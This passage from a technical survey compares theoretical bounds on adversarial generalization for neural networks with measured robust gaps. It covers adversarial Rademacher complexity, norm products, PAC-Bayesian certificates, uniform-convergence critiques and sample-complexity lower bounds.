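which is 0 for $t\le1/4$ and 1 for $t\ge3/4$. The original coordinates are all 0 or 1, so an attack with $p=\infty$ and radius up to $1/4$ has no effect on what the later layers receive. The extra layer needs a number of weights proportional to the input dimension, which leaves the order of the bound unchanged. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore also at least of order $P\,l\log(P/l)$. The upper bound does not carry over so easily, because its proof counts the output patterns at finitely many inputs, whereas a robust error depends on a whole ball.

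The construction does not show that norm-based bounds need a depth factor, because it requires very large weights. The last digit changes between neighboring multiples of $2^{-m}$, so the part of the network that reads the digits must have a slope of at least $2^m$. With Bartlett and colleagues' choice of $m$, this slope is $(P/l)^{l/16}$, or about 13 million for 19 layers with a million weights each.

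The logarithm of that slope is proportional to $l\log(P/l)$. If $\log K$ is of this size, the weight-counting bound has the same order as the VC lower bound, at least if it extends to the biases and layer-skipping connections that Bartlett and colleagues allow. The factor $l$ in the VC dimension then corresponds to the logarithm of the product of norms.

### Depth and width early in training

All these bounds cover the worst network in a class. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, NeurIPS 2023) instead analyzes networks with random weights during the first steps of adversarial training.

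At initialization, the product of norms greatly overestimates how much such networks typically amplify a signal. A common initialization for ReLU gives the weights variance $2/h$. Each spectral norm is then about 2.8, and the product over 19 layers is about 380 million. But on average a ReLU layer preserves the length of a signal, because the weights double its squared length and the activation halves it. Accordingly, Kumano and colleagues' bound on how much an attack can change the output does not grow with depth at this variance. The worst network within the same norm limits can still amplify a signal by the full product.

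They then follow the network's capacity, measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the sensitivity of the outputs to them. After $t$ training steps it is of order

$$l-\frac{t\,l^2}{h},$$

with constants omitted, including the attack radius. Doubling the depth doubles the initial capacity but quadruples the rate of loss. Doubling the width halves the rate of loss. To keep that rate constant, a network with twice as many layers needs four times the width.

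The derivation assumes very wide networks whose weights remain independent and Gaussian, which is plausible only early in training. In one setting with MNIST digits, this early period lasted about 160 steps. The derivation also measures an attack by how far it moves the output, and replaces this distance with an upper bound. Kumano and colleagues report that some of their predictions diverge from the measurements as training continues.

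The Fisher–Rao norm describes a single network during training, so the formula does not prove that any factor in an ARC bound is necessary. The formula concerns whether the network can fit the attacked training images at all. In the paper's experiments with $\epsilon=0.3$, a plain network with 20 layers of width 256 could not be trained adversarially, but one of width 512 could. The paper also proves that residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past each layer, remain trainable under the same assumptions.

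## How large the bounds are beside measured gaps, and whether they move together

Xiao and colleagues evaluated their bound on 88 trained networks from the VGG family, a standard design that stacks layers of small convolutional filters. The networks have 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers. Some were trained on ordinary images and others on attacked ones, with images from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attack was PGD with $p=\infty$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

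To apply the bound to a trained network, they set each limit $M_j$ to the measured norm of that layer. For the margin $\gamma$ they took the 5th percentile of the margins over the training set, measured on attacked images if the network had trained on them. About 5 percent of the training images then count as failures in the theorem. These are the errors of the 19-layer network, VGG-19, on CIFAR-10:

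| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Standard | attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The theorem requires norm limits that do not depend on the data, so we cannot insert the trained network's norms directly. However, a ReLU network without biases computes the same function after any rescaling of its layers that preserves the product of their norms, so only the ratio $\prod_jM_j/\gamma$ matters. We can fix a list of 100 possible ratios in advance, apply the theorem to each with $\delta/100$ in place of $\delta$, and round the measured ratio up to the next one on the list. For $\delta=0.01$ and 50,000 images, this raises the confidence term only from 0.022 to 0.030.

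### What the figure of $10^9$ measures

Xiao and colleagues write that the bounds for their VGG networks exceed $10^9$ on CIFAR-10, and they call this the main limitation of their work. The plot they cite for it compares Frobenius norms, so $10^9$ is probably only part of the bound: the product of the layer norms, perhaps already divided by the margin.

If so, the full bound is much larger. Their theorem for several classes also contains a constant of 48, a factor of $h\sqrt{l\log l}$ for width $h$ and depth $l$, and a factor of $\sqrt d\,(1+\epsilon)/\sqrt n$ for inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1. The width and depth factor is about 3,800 with 512 channels as the width and 19 layers, and the last factor is about 0.26 on CIFAR-10. Multiplying all the factors gives a bound on ARC of about $5\times10^{13}$.

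Even this estimate understates the bound. The convolutional layers of VGG-19 contain about 20 million weights, so the unsimplified factor for width and depth, $\sqrt{W\log(3l)}$ with $W$ the number of weights, is closer to 9,000. A $3\times3$ filter can also multiply the length of its input by up to three times the filter's Frobenius norm, because each pixel enters up to nine patches. If the measured norms are filter norms, a rigorous bound for the 16 convolutional layers may need a further factor of $3^{16}$, or about 43 million.

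### Dividing out width and depth

Most open questions about upper and lower bounds on ARC concern the width and depth factors. The table shows what would remain, under either reading of the $10^9$, if someone proved both factors unnecessary.

| Factors kept | If $10^9$ is the whole bound | If $10^9$ is the norm product over the margin |
|---|---|---|
| All | $10^9$ | $5\times10^{13}$ |
| All except width and depth | 260,000 | $1.2\times10^{10}$ |
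| All except width, depth and the constant 48 | 5,400 | $2.6\times10^8$ |

Every entry is vacuous as a bound on an error rate. Even if the width, depth and constant were removed from the bound on ARC, it would drop below $1/2$ only when the ratio of norm product to margin was below about 2.

Better proofs cannot remove what is left in the last row, at least for margins, because the entry on the right matches the lower bound for the margin class up to a constant. A class with norm limits this large has an ARC of order $10^8$ on some datasets, with either ReLU or the identity activation. Spectral norms would make the product smaller, but bounds for classes with only spectral limits need a width factor of at least $\sqrt h$.

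The ARC of the losses never exceeds $1/2$, and the measured gap gives a lower bound on it. The calculation that gave a minimum of 0.23 for the ResNet gives 0.28 for the adversarially trained VGG-19. So we know the VGG-19's ARC to within a factor of two without measuring any weights, while the norm-based bound is off by at least nine orders of magnitude.

For the 2020 and 2021 methods, whose robust gap is about 20 points, the minimum is only 0.09. A smaller gap widens the range in which a bound is useful, but a norm product this large still puts the bound far outside that range.

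### Reading an upper bound as a proportion

A bound can be far too large and still be informative if it rises and falls with the gap. Xiao and colleagues treat the gaps as proportional to the bounds. They write each bound as $C\cdot W$, where $W$ is the norm product divided by the margin and $C$ contains everything that does not depend on training. Under this assumption, the robust gap of the adversarially trained network is proportional to $C_{adv}W_{adv}$ and its ordinary gap to $C_{std}W_{adv}$.

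The theorem doesn't support this step, because an upper bound of 100 on two quantities is compatible with any pair of values below 100, whichever is larger. The numbers don't support it either. The ratio $C_{adv}/C_{std}$ is about 900 for VGG-19, whereas the robust gap is only 2.2 times the ordinary gap. Under strict proportionality, the ordinary gap of 26 points would imply a robust gap of about 24,000 points. If we drop the width and depth factors as artefacts of the proof, the predicted ratio falls to about 1.06 for typical CIFAR-10 images, which is too small.

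The bounds do not always put the gaps in the right order. For the normally trained network, the robust bound is larger than the ordinary bound, but the robust gap is 0 and the ordinary gap is 10.45 points. Xiao and colleagues call this a degenerate case. They argue that both the gap and the bound are trivial because the network has not fitted any of the attacked training images. They therefore restrict the analysis to the three cases with training errors near zero.

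That restriction is reasonable, but it implies that the gap depends on how well the network fits its training data, which is not part of $C\cdot W$. It also leaves very little to test. An attack can only add errors, so robust test error is never below ordinary test error. When both training errors are close to zero, each gap nearly equals the corresponding test error, so the robust gap has to be larger whatever the weights are. Among the three remaining gaps, only the comparison between the two ordinary gaps could have come out differently. Those gaps are 26.34 points after adversarial training and 10.45 points after standard training.

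In this comparison, the norms and the gap do rise together. Across the VGG architectures and both datasets, adversarial training produced larger norm products than standard training. It also produced smaller margins on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that training moves toward large norms because networks with small norms may be unable to fit the attacked training images. The two groups of networks learned from different images, so the larger norms might accompany the larger gap without causing it.

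### Five times as many images

Sample size gives a cleaner test because the bound contains $1/\sqrt n$ explicitly. Xiao and colleagues report CIFAR-100 accuracies for training sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images. If the norms and margins stayed the same, a fivefold increase in $n$ would divide the bound by about 2.2.

With standard training, the accuracy of the 16-layer network rose from 26 to 63 percent. If it fitted its training images almost perfectly, as the networks did on CIFAR-10, its gap fell by a factor of 2, from 74 to 37 points. With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose only from 12 to 19 percent. On the same assumption, the robust gap fell by a factor of less than 1.1, from 88 to 81 points. For the 19-layer network, the factors were about 1.8 and 1.1.

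So the ordinary gap shrank at roughly the rate in the bound, while the robust gap hardly changed. The bound would have followed the robust gap only if the ratio of norms to margin had doubled as the training set grew. The authors consider 50,000 images too few to train these networks acceptably on CIFAR-100, and a gap this close to 100 points leaves little room for a trend to appear.

### Weight decay

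Weight decay changes the norms directly. Adding it to adversarial training lowered both the norm products and the robust gap in the 16-layer and 19-layer networks, which is consistent with the theory.

As Xiao and colleagues then raised the weight decay from $0.001$ to $0.009$, the norms fell and the training error rose. The robust gap was smallest between $0.003$ and $0.007$. From $0.006$ upward the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so the network misclassified more than 5 percent of its attacked training images. At $0.009$ both training and test error reached 90 percent, the error of random guessing among ten classes, so the gap had closed for the same reason as in the normally trained network.

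Robust accuracy was highest at a weight decay of $0.0005$, well below the range with the smallest gap. Choosing the weight decay with the smallest gap would therefore have produced a less robust network. Yin and colleagues' experiments with an $l_1$ penalty on MNIST have the same weakness.

The smallest "weight norm" in this series was $6.01\times10^{12}$, at a weight decay of $0.004$, compared with $1.90\times10^{12}$ for standard training. These values are probably norm products divided by the margin, since the paper reports that the norms fall steadily over the whole range, and their product alone would not have its minimum in the middle. Either way, a product of 19 norms triples if each norm is only about 6 percent larger. Multiplication magnifies such small differences, so the plots use a logarithmic scale.

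### Correlations across 1,344 networks

The VGG study mainly compares two groups of networks. A much larger experiment by Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), varied eight aspects of training and tested which measurable properties of a network go along with its robust gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$ with every combination of the following choices:

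- three residual architectures, ResNet18 and two wider and deeper ones
- standard training or one of three adversarial methods, the latter with 1 or 10 attack steps
- an ordinary optimizer or one that also perturbs the weights
- four batch sizes
- training with or without image augmentation, extra data and early stopping

The resulting robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65 percent accuracy on attacked test images. Early stopping is among the choices because robust test accuracy tends to fall late in training while robust training accuracy still rises, a pattern called robust overfitting.

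For each property, they computed Kendall's rank correlation with the gap. Kendall's coefficient is the share of network pairs in which the network with the larger value of the property also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A coefficient of 0.37 means the two orderings agree in about 69 percent of pairs, and 0 means they agree in half, as expected by chance. Rank correlation is a lenient test for a bound because it depends only on the order of the values, not their size.

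The table gives the coefficient for all networks, the average coefficient among networks with the same architecture, and the average among networks whose losses on attacked training images fall in the same 0.1-wide range.

| Property | All networks | Same architecture | Similar attacked training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | – | −0.23 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
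| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Attacked training loss | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.12 |

Among networks with the same architecture, the product of Frobenius norms correlates with the gap to some degree, which supports Xiao and colleagues' observation. The relation is weaker between architectures because the scale of the product changes. The logarithm of the product was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet18 and 140 to 200 for one of the larger networks. Some definitions of the measure use squared norms, but even if these logarithms do too, the smallest product of unsquared norms is about $7\times10^{10}$. The very large values in the VGG study are therefore not unique to that architecture.

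Xiao and colleagues' bound depends on the square root of the number of parameters, but that number has no visible relation to the measured gap. Among networks with similar attacked training loss, the larger ones even tended to have smaller gaps. The comparison covers only three architectures, so it is weak evidence about size in general, but it does not support explaining robust gaps by a width factor.

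The product of spectral norms does no better, with a coefficient of 0.03 for a fixed architecture, even though it is never larger than the product of Frobenius norms and appears in most of the sharper covering bounds. A smaller quantity in a bound is therefore not necessarily a better predictor.

The loss on attacked training images is by far the strongest predictor in the table. In about 89 percent of pairs, the network with the lower loss had the larger gap. The failed networks again cause this, since a network that fits few attacked training images has little accuracy to lose on new ones. Any property that reflects how closely a network fits its training data will correlate with the gap for this reason alone. Within groups of similar loss, the coefficient for the product of Frobenius norms is 0.11, or agreement in about 56 percent of pairs. These groups mix architectures, so 0.11 should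 be compared with 0.18, not 0.37. The study does not report results with both loss and architecture held fixed.

The path norm does better. Computing it means squaring every weight, feeding in an image of ones and adding up the outputs. In a network without shortcuts, this sum has one term for every path from input to output, equal to the product of the squared weights along that path. The total is at most the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, and it can be far smaller when large weights in neighboring layers don't lie on the same paths. The lower bounds on ARC show that any bound for a class defined by layer norms must include the full product, because the class contains networks whose large weights do lie on the same paths, but they don't imply that the trained network is one of those networks.

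In the experiment, networks with larger input gradients, meaning their loss was more sensitive to the input, tended to have smaller robust gaps, even among networks with similar attacked training loss. Slope-based bounds would suggest the opposite. Chu's bound on the difference between adversarial and standard complexity, for example, grows with the largest slope in the class. The result does not contradict Chu's theorem, which bounds the worst case over a class, but a network's measured slope is evidently not a substitute for its gap.

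The bounds contain $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin, so a larger margin should go with a smaller gap. But a larger average margin in predicted probability on attacked training images goes with a larger gap, with a coefficient of 0.79. The 10th-percentile margin is closer to the $\gamma$ in the theorems. Its inverse increases with the gap, as the bounds predict, with a coefficient of 0.35, but this falls to 0.05 among models with similar attacked training loss.

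Kim, Park and colleagues also examined more than 100 published networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. For a fixed architecture, the average coefficient for the product of Frobenius norms was 0.12 on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.40) and 0.30 on CIFAR-100 (standard deviation 0.30). The networks also differ in activation functions and training data, and Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that these differences may blur the relation.

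Measures of generalization on unperturbed inputs have also proved less reliable than they first seemed. Yin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that bounds normalized by the margin "tend to match the experimental results". Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, then tested whether each of 24 measures ranks pairs of networks correctly in every experimental setting, not just on average. None did across CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, although several succeeded in most settings. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile such measures are, adds that modest changes in training barely affect test accuracy but greatly change many of the measures. An adversarial bound built from the same norms has this weakness even without an attack.

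### Random weights and bounds below 1

Numerically useful bounds exist for a different kind of classifier, a network that draws its weights at random for each prediction. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, found that the best Rademacher bounds of the time were vacuous for ReLU networks trained in the usual way, but they obtained error bounds below 1 for random-weight networks on ordinary inputs. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, extended this approach to Euclidean attacks.

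Their certificate combines two kinds of randomness.

1. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and outputs the class that the underlying network predicts most often. If this class has probability $q>1/2$, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can change the output, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.
2. For a chosen radius $R$, a training image counts as a success only if the output is correct and the guaranteed radius is at least $R$. Sampling the noise is enough to check this with high confidence, so there is no need to search the ball for the worst input.
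3. The weights come from a distribution $Q$, here a Gaussian around the trained values. A PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds the average error on new data by the average error on the training data and the distance between $Q$ and a reference distribution $Q_0$, called the prior.

Write $\hat L$ for the average training loss in step 2 and $L$ for the expected robust error on new data, both averaged over $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

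$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat L,L)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}n$$

whenever $L>\hat L$. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\mathrm{kl}(a,b)$ is the same divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. For instance, a training loss of 0.30 and a divergence of 5,000 on 50,000 images would give a bound of about 0.52, whatever the number of weights.

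No product of norms appears. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma_w$ for every weight, centered at $W$ and $W^0$, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_w^2}\sum_{j=1}^l\|W_j-W_j^0\|_F^2,$$

so the layers contribute to a sum. A product of norms protects against the worst way in which a change in one layer could grow in later layers. The random network instead reveals during training how much noise in its weights it tolerates on actual images, and $1/\sigma_w$ records the answer. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues accordingly treat $1/\sigma_w$ as the counterpart of the product in older bounds.

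The product returns as soon as we ask for a guarantee about a single network with fixed weights. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, build on a robust PAC-Bayesian bound of this kind, which has the order

$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,l\,\sqrt{h\ln(lh)}}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_j\|W_j\|_2\,\Big(\sum_j\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2}\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\|W_j\|_2$ is the spectral norm. To pass from random weights to fixed ones, the proof must ensure that, with probability at least $1/2$, the noise moves the outputs by less than $\gamma/4$ at every input. If the only information about the network is its layer norms, this permits less noise the larger their product is, and less noise means a larger divergence. Jin and colleagues refine the bound by allowing correlated weights, and they use it to design a training penalty, for which its size matters less than its direction.

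### What the certificates cover

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues computed the bound over a range of Euclidean radii $R$ for a network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST and a VGG-style network with 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the bounds were below 1 and only slightly above the certified error on held-out images. The gap between the certified training error and the bound was about the same for both networks, despite their difference in size. Adversarial training lowered the certified error without noticeably widening this gap.

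In a simple linear case, randomizing the weights provably raises the expected robust loss. Smoothing the network with input noise counteracts this by limiting how fast the output probabilities can change, whatever the weights are. On CIFAR-10, the certified error of the smoothed networks was lower than the error of unsmoothed, deterministic networks under PGD, even though PGD can only underestimate the true robust error.

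None of these values is directly comparable to the gap of 58.9 points for VGG-19, because they concern a random, smoothed classifier and a Euclidean attack. A certificate at radius $R$ covers an attack with $p=\infty$ only up to radius $R/\sqrt d$, so we would need $R=1.74$ to cover the usual $8/255$ on CIFAR-10. With $\sigma=0.5$, a value from one of their experiments, the most frequent class would then need a probability of at least 99.975 percent under the noise.

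A bound below 1 is also easy to obtain from held-out data, without any theory of networks. Suppose we set aside 10,000 images, train on the rest and measure the network's robust error on the held-out images. With 99 percent probability, the true robust error exceeds the measured one by at most 1.5 percentage points, provided we can compute the robust losses. Bounding the error from the training data, as the PAC-Bayesian certificate does, is more ambitious.

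On CIFAR-10, however, the certificate depended heavily on a good prior. Without a learned prior, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues could not train a network that did better than random guessing. The theorem requires the prior to be independent of the images used to compute the bound, so it has to be learned from other images. Much of what the final network learned about CIFAR-10 is therefore already in the prior, and the divergence measures only the changes made afterwards.

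## What lower bounds on learning add to lower bounds on complexity

The complexity of a class depends on its worst members, and a training method need not return any of them. For example, the class of functions with dips has losses with the maximal ARC of $1/2$, and its worst member has a robust gap close to 1. But the class also contains the function with no dips, which has robust loss 0 on both training and new data. A learner biased toward small slopes returns that function, so its robust gap is 0. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe their lower bound as one on Rademacher complexity rather than on generalization.

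A proof for unperturbed inputs shows that the problem can remain even when the complexity bound covers only the functions that training can return.

### Good classifiers with maximal complexity

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, apply the remedy as fully as possible. They fix a distribution and a training method, set aside a small share $\delta$ of the possible training samples, and keep only the classifiers that the method returns on the remaining samples. They then find the largest gap between the test error of any such classifier and its error on any of those samples. No two-sided uniform bound for the method can be smaller than this gap.

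In their linear example, each input consists of a signal $2yu$, where $\|u\|_2=1/\sqrt n$, and a noise vector $z$ with $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/D$. The dimension $D$ is much larger than $n$, and $\|z\|_2^2$ is close to 32. After one gradient step from zero, the weights are $2nu$ on the signal part and $\sum_iy_iz_i$ on the noise part.

1. The signal contributes exactly 4 to the margin at every point.
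2. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is negligible, so the test error is close to 0.
3. On a training input, the noise vector is itself part of the weights and adds about 32. The margin is 36.
4. If we reverse the noise vector of a training input, the margin becomes $4-32=-28$.

Reversing all the noise in a sample gives an equally likely sample. If $\delta\le1/4$, excluding a share $\delta$ of the samples still leaves some sample together with its reversal, so some classifier in the pruned class is wrong on every point of a sample that the bound must cover. The smallest uniform bound is therefore nearly 1.

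The same trick determines the Rademacher complexity. Reversing the noise only at the points with random sign $+1$ gives another equally likely sample, and the classifier trained on it misclassifies exactly those points of the original sample. So when $\delta$ is small, the zero-one losses of the pruned class have Rademacher complexity close to the maximum of $1/2$, although almost every classifier in the class has a test error near 0.

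Nagarajan and Kolter note that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds. The deviation in their example is harmless because it comes from a good classifier doing badly on an unlucky sample. Their argument might not apply to a bound on overfitting alone, but they know of no existing technique that provides one, and they show that PAC-Bayesian bounds are subject to the same limit. Their theorem also doesn't settle whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

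They observed similar behavior in trained networks. In one experiment, two classes lay on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons learned to separate the classes using $n$ training examples, with $n$ ranging from 4,000 to 65,000, and its test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified all of them. In another experiment, with five-layer networks trained on MNIST with a batch size of 1, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, while two norm-based bounds grew like $n^{0.68}$ because the weight norms grew. At these rates, five times as many images would halve the error and triple the bounds. The bounds scaled better with $n$ when the batches were larger.

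### The same classifier under attack

All of this concerns ordinary errors, and there seems to be no published adversarial version. The linear example gives an adversarial version with little extra work. Its weight vector has Euclidean norm $6\sqrt n$, so a Euclidean attack of radius $\epsilon$ lowers every margin by $6\epsilon\sqrt n$.

| Radius | Margin on training points | Margin on new points | Margin with reversed noise | Robust gap |
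|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 4 | −28 | near 0 |
| $0.5/\sqrt n$ | 33 | 1 | −31 | near 0 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 30 | −2 | −34 | near 1 |

The complexity of the pruned class is close to $1/2$ in all three rows, because the argument with partly reversed noise still works. In the second row, the attack covers a quarter of the distance from a class center to the ideal boundary, but the robust gap is still near 0, so uniform convergence fails for robust losses just as it does for ordinary ones. In the third row, the classifier does overfit, so any correct bound must be vacuous. With the same training method and distribution, high complexity can therefore occur with almost no robust gap or with the largest possible one.

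The result is the same if the single step is a step of adversarial training. When the weights are zero, the output does not depend on the input, so a gradient-based attack that starts from the original input stays there.

### Replies to the argument

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor, and prove another such failure for linear regression with more parameters than samples. They propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate predictor instead. The generalization gap of the learned predictor is then the sum of the surrogate's gap and two differences between the predictors, one in test error and one in training error. In the linear example, we can get a surrogate by setting the noise weights to zero. This surrogate has few parameters and margin 4 everywhere, and we then have to show directly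 that the noise weights do little harm on new data.

Under attack, that last step can account for the whole gap. The surrogate has weights of norm $2\sqrt n$, so at radius $1/\sqrt n$ its margin on new points is 2. The learned classifier's margin is −2, because the noise that the surrogate discards triples the penalty.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, object to the example with spheres. (Despite the title, they study ordinary errors.) For infinitely wide ReLU networks whose only bias is in the output layer, they show that moving a point from radius $r$ to radius $r'$ along the same ray changes the output from $f$ to

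$$\frac{r'}rf+\Big(1-\frac{r'}r\Big)c,$$

where $c$ depends on the training set and the size of the bias. The network fits the labels $+1$ on the inner sphere and $-1$ on the outer one, so with radii 1 and 1.1 it classifies all the moved points correctly only if $c$ exceeds 11. A larger output bias achieves this. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from this dataset and from the network's reliance on angles, and they doubt its relevance to realistic data. Their remedy does not affect the linear example.

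Two other papers, neither of which considers adversarial attacks, disagree about how much norm-based bounds can explain in linear problems. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) restricts the uniform bound to predictors that fit the training data exactly. For linear regression on Gaussian data, this is enough to explain why some of these predictors predict well despite fitting noise. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) considers bounds proportional to a power of $1/\gamma$, the form that the norm-based bounds on ARC share. In a high-dimensional linear classification problem, if such a bound is also valid for a certain companion distribution, then with probability near $1/2$ it stays above a constant even for the classifier with the largest possible margin.

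### A Gaussian model in which every learner needs more data

A lower bound on learning avoids these disputes because it holds for any learning algorithm. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves one for a mixture of two Gaussians. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is Gaussian with mean $y\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$, so its entries have size about 1, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

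A single example $(x_1,y_1)$ is enough for ordinary classification. The linear classifier with weights $y_1x_1$ has an average margin of about $d$ on new data, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, so in high dimensions its error is below 1 percent if $\sigma^2$ is at most about $0.43\sqrt d$.

Now let the adversary move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm the expected robust error is at least $\frac12(1-1/d)$ as long as

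$$n\le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

The proof draws $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and considers what $n$ examples reveal about it.

1. Given the sample, $\theta$ is again Gaussian, with a mean vector $\bar z$ that anyone can compute. The entries of $\bar z$ have typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times as big.
2. If no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one.
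3. To anyone who knows only the sample, both classes now have the same distribution, centered at the origin. No classifier can do better than guessing.

For $\epsilon$ between $\frac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, the classifier whose weights are the average of the vectors $y_ix_i$ succeeds with a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. The lower bound is therefore tight up to a logarithmic factor.

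The proof doesn't use ARC because it involves no class of functions. It bounds the robust test error rather than the gap between training and test error, because it doesn't involve training error either. For example, a constant classifier has a robust error of about $1/2$ on both training and new data, so it satisfies the theorem with a gap near 0.

For the averaging classifier, the difficulty does appear as a gap. In units of $d$, its worst-case margin is about $1+s-0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{1+s}$ on training points and $1-0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{1+s}$ on new ones, where $s=\sigma^2/n$. The first is positive for every $\epsilon\le1$, but the second is negative when $n$ is small. With far fewer than $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples in a high dimension, the classifier is robust on its training data but on almost none of the new data.

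The effect is modest at the dimension of small images. With $\epsilon=1/2$, $d=3{,}072$ and the largest permitted $\sigma$, the averaging classifier breaks even at about 5 examples instead of 1. In a hundred million dimensions, it needs about 800 examples to break even, and the proof rules out success with fewer than about 25.

The number of examples needed depends on the data distribution as well as the dimension. In a second model by the same authors, each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, at attack radii of order $d^{-1/4}$. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any attack of radius below 1, and one example is then enough. Consistent with this, adding an explicit thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images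 needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Learners that may leave the class

In the binary model, the remedy is to return a classifier that isn't linear. A learner is proper if it must return a member of the class being learned, and improper otherwise. For ordinary classification, if a class can be learned under every distribution, a proper learner can learn it, and uniform convergence is necessary for such learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that this doesn't make uniform convergence an explanation of why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. Montasser and colleagues show that uniform convergence isn't necessary for robust classification.

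Proper learners fail on these classes of VC dimension 1 because they must return a classifier from the class, and every classifier in the class has weak points. The construction uses $3m$ points with label $+1$ and, for every choice of $m$ of them, a classifier that an attack can fool at exactly those $m$ points. If the data come uniformly from $2m$ of the points, one classifier in the class is robustly perfect. A proper learner that has seen $m$ examples can choose a classifier whose weak points are all unseen, but it cannot tell which unseen points belong to the distribution. Its robust error is at least $1/4$ on average and exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$. The classifier that always outputs $+1$ would be perfect, but it is not in the class.

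Montasser and colleagues construct an improper learner for classes of finite VC dimension $v$ and bound its robust error without using the complexity of the robust losses. The learner minimizes the robust training error on many small subsets of the sample, then uses boosting to combine the results into a majority vote that is robustly correct on the entire sample. A small number $k$ of the examples determines the vote. A classifier that depends on only $k$ of the $n$ examples and is robustly correct on all $n$ has, with high probability, a robust error of order at most $(k\log n)/n$ on new data. For this learner, $k$ is of order $vv^*$, where $v^*$ is the VC dimension after points and classifiers exchange roles. For linear classifiers $v^*$ is of order $v$, but in general it can be exponential in $v$.

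A very large ARC may therefore reflect the requirement to pick a single member of the class, which adversarial training of a network meets. But the ARC of a class with fixed norm limits shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so for such classes the proper learner that minimizes robust training loss succeeds once $n$ is large enough. The separation shown by Montasser and colleagues can matter for these classes only at sample sizes where the ARC is still large.

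They also give a lower bound that holds for improper learners. It depends on the number of points that could each be a perturbed version of either a positive or a negative example, such that for every pattern of labels some classifier is robustly correct on the corresponding examples. The number of samples any robust learner needs is at least proportional to this count. They leave open whether a finite count is also enough for robust learning.

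### Bounds that follow the training run

Stability analysis does not use the hypothesis class. Suppose we run the same training method on two samples that differ in one example. If the two resulting robust losses differ on average by at most $\beta$ at every point, the expected robust gap is at most $\beta$.

Suppose the ordinary loss is convex in the weights with slope at most $L$, its gradient is Lipschitz in the weights, and moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Kr$. Training takes $T$ stochastic gradient steps of a small enough size $\alpha$, each on one random example and its worst Euclidean perturbation.

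1. With probability $1/n$ a step uses the example in which the samples differ. The two weight vectors then move apart by at most $2\alpha L$.
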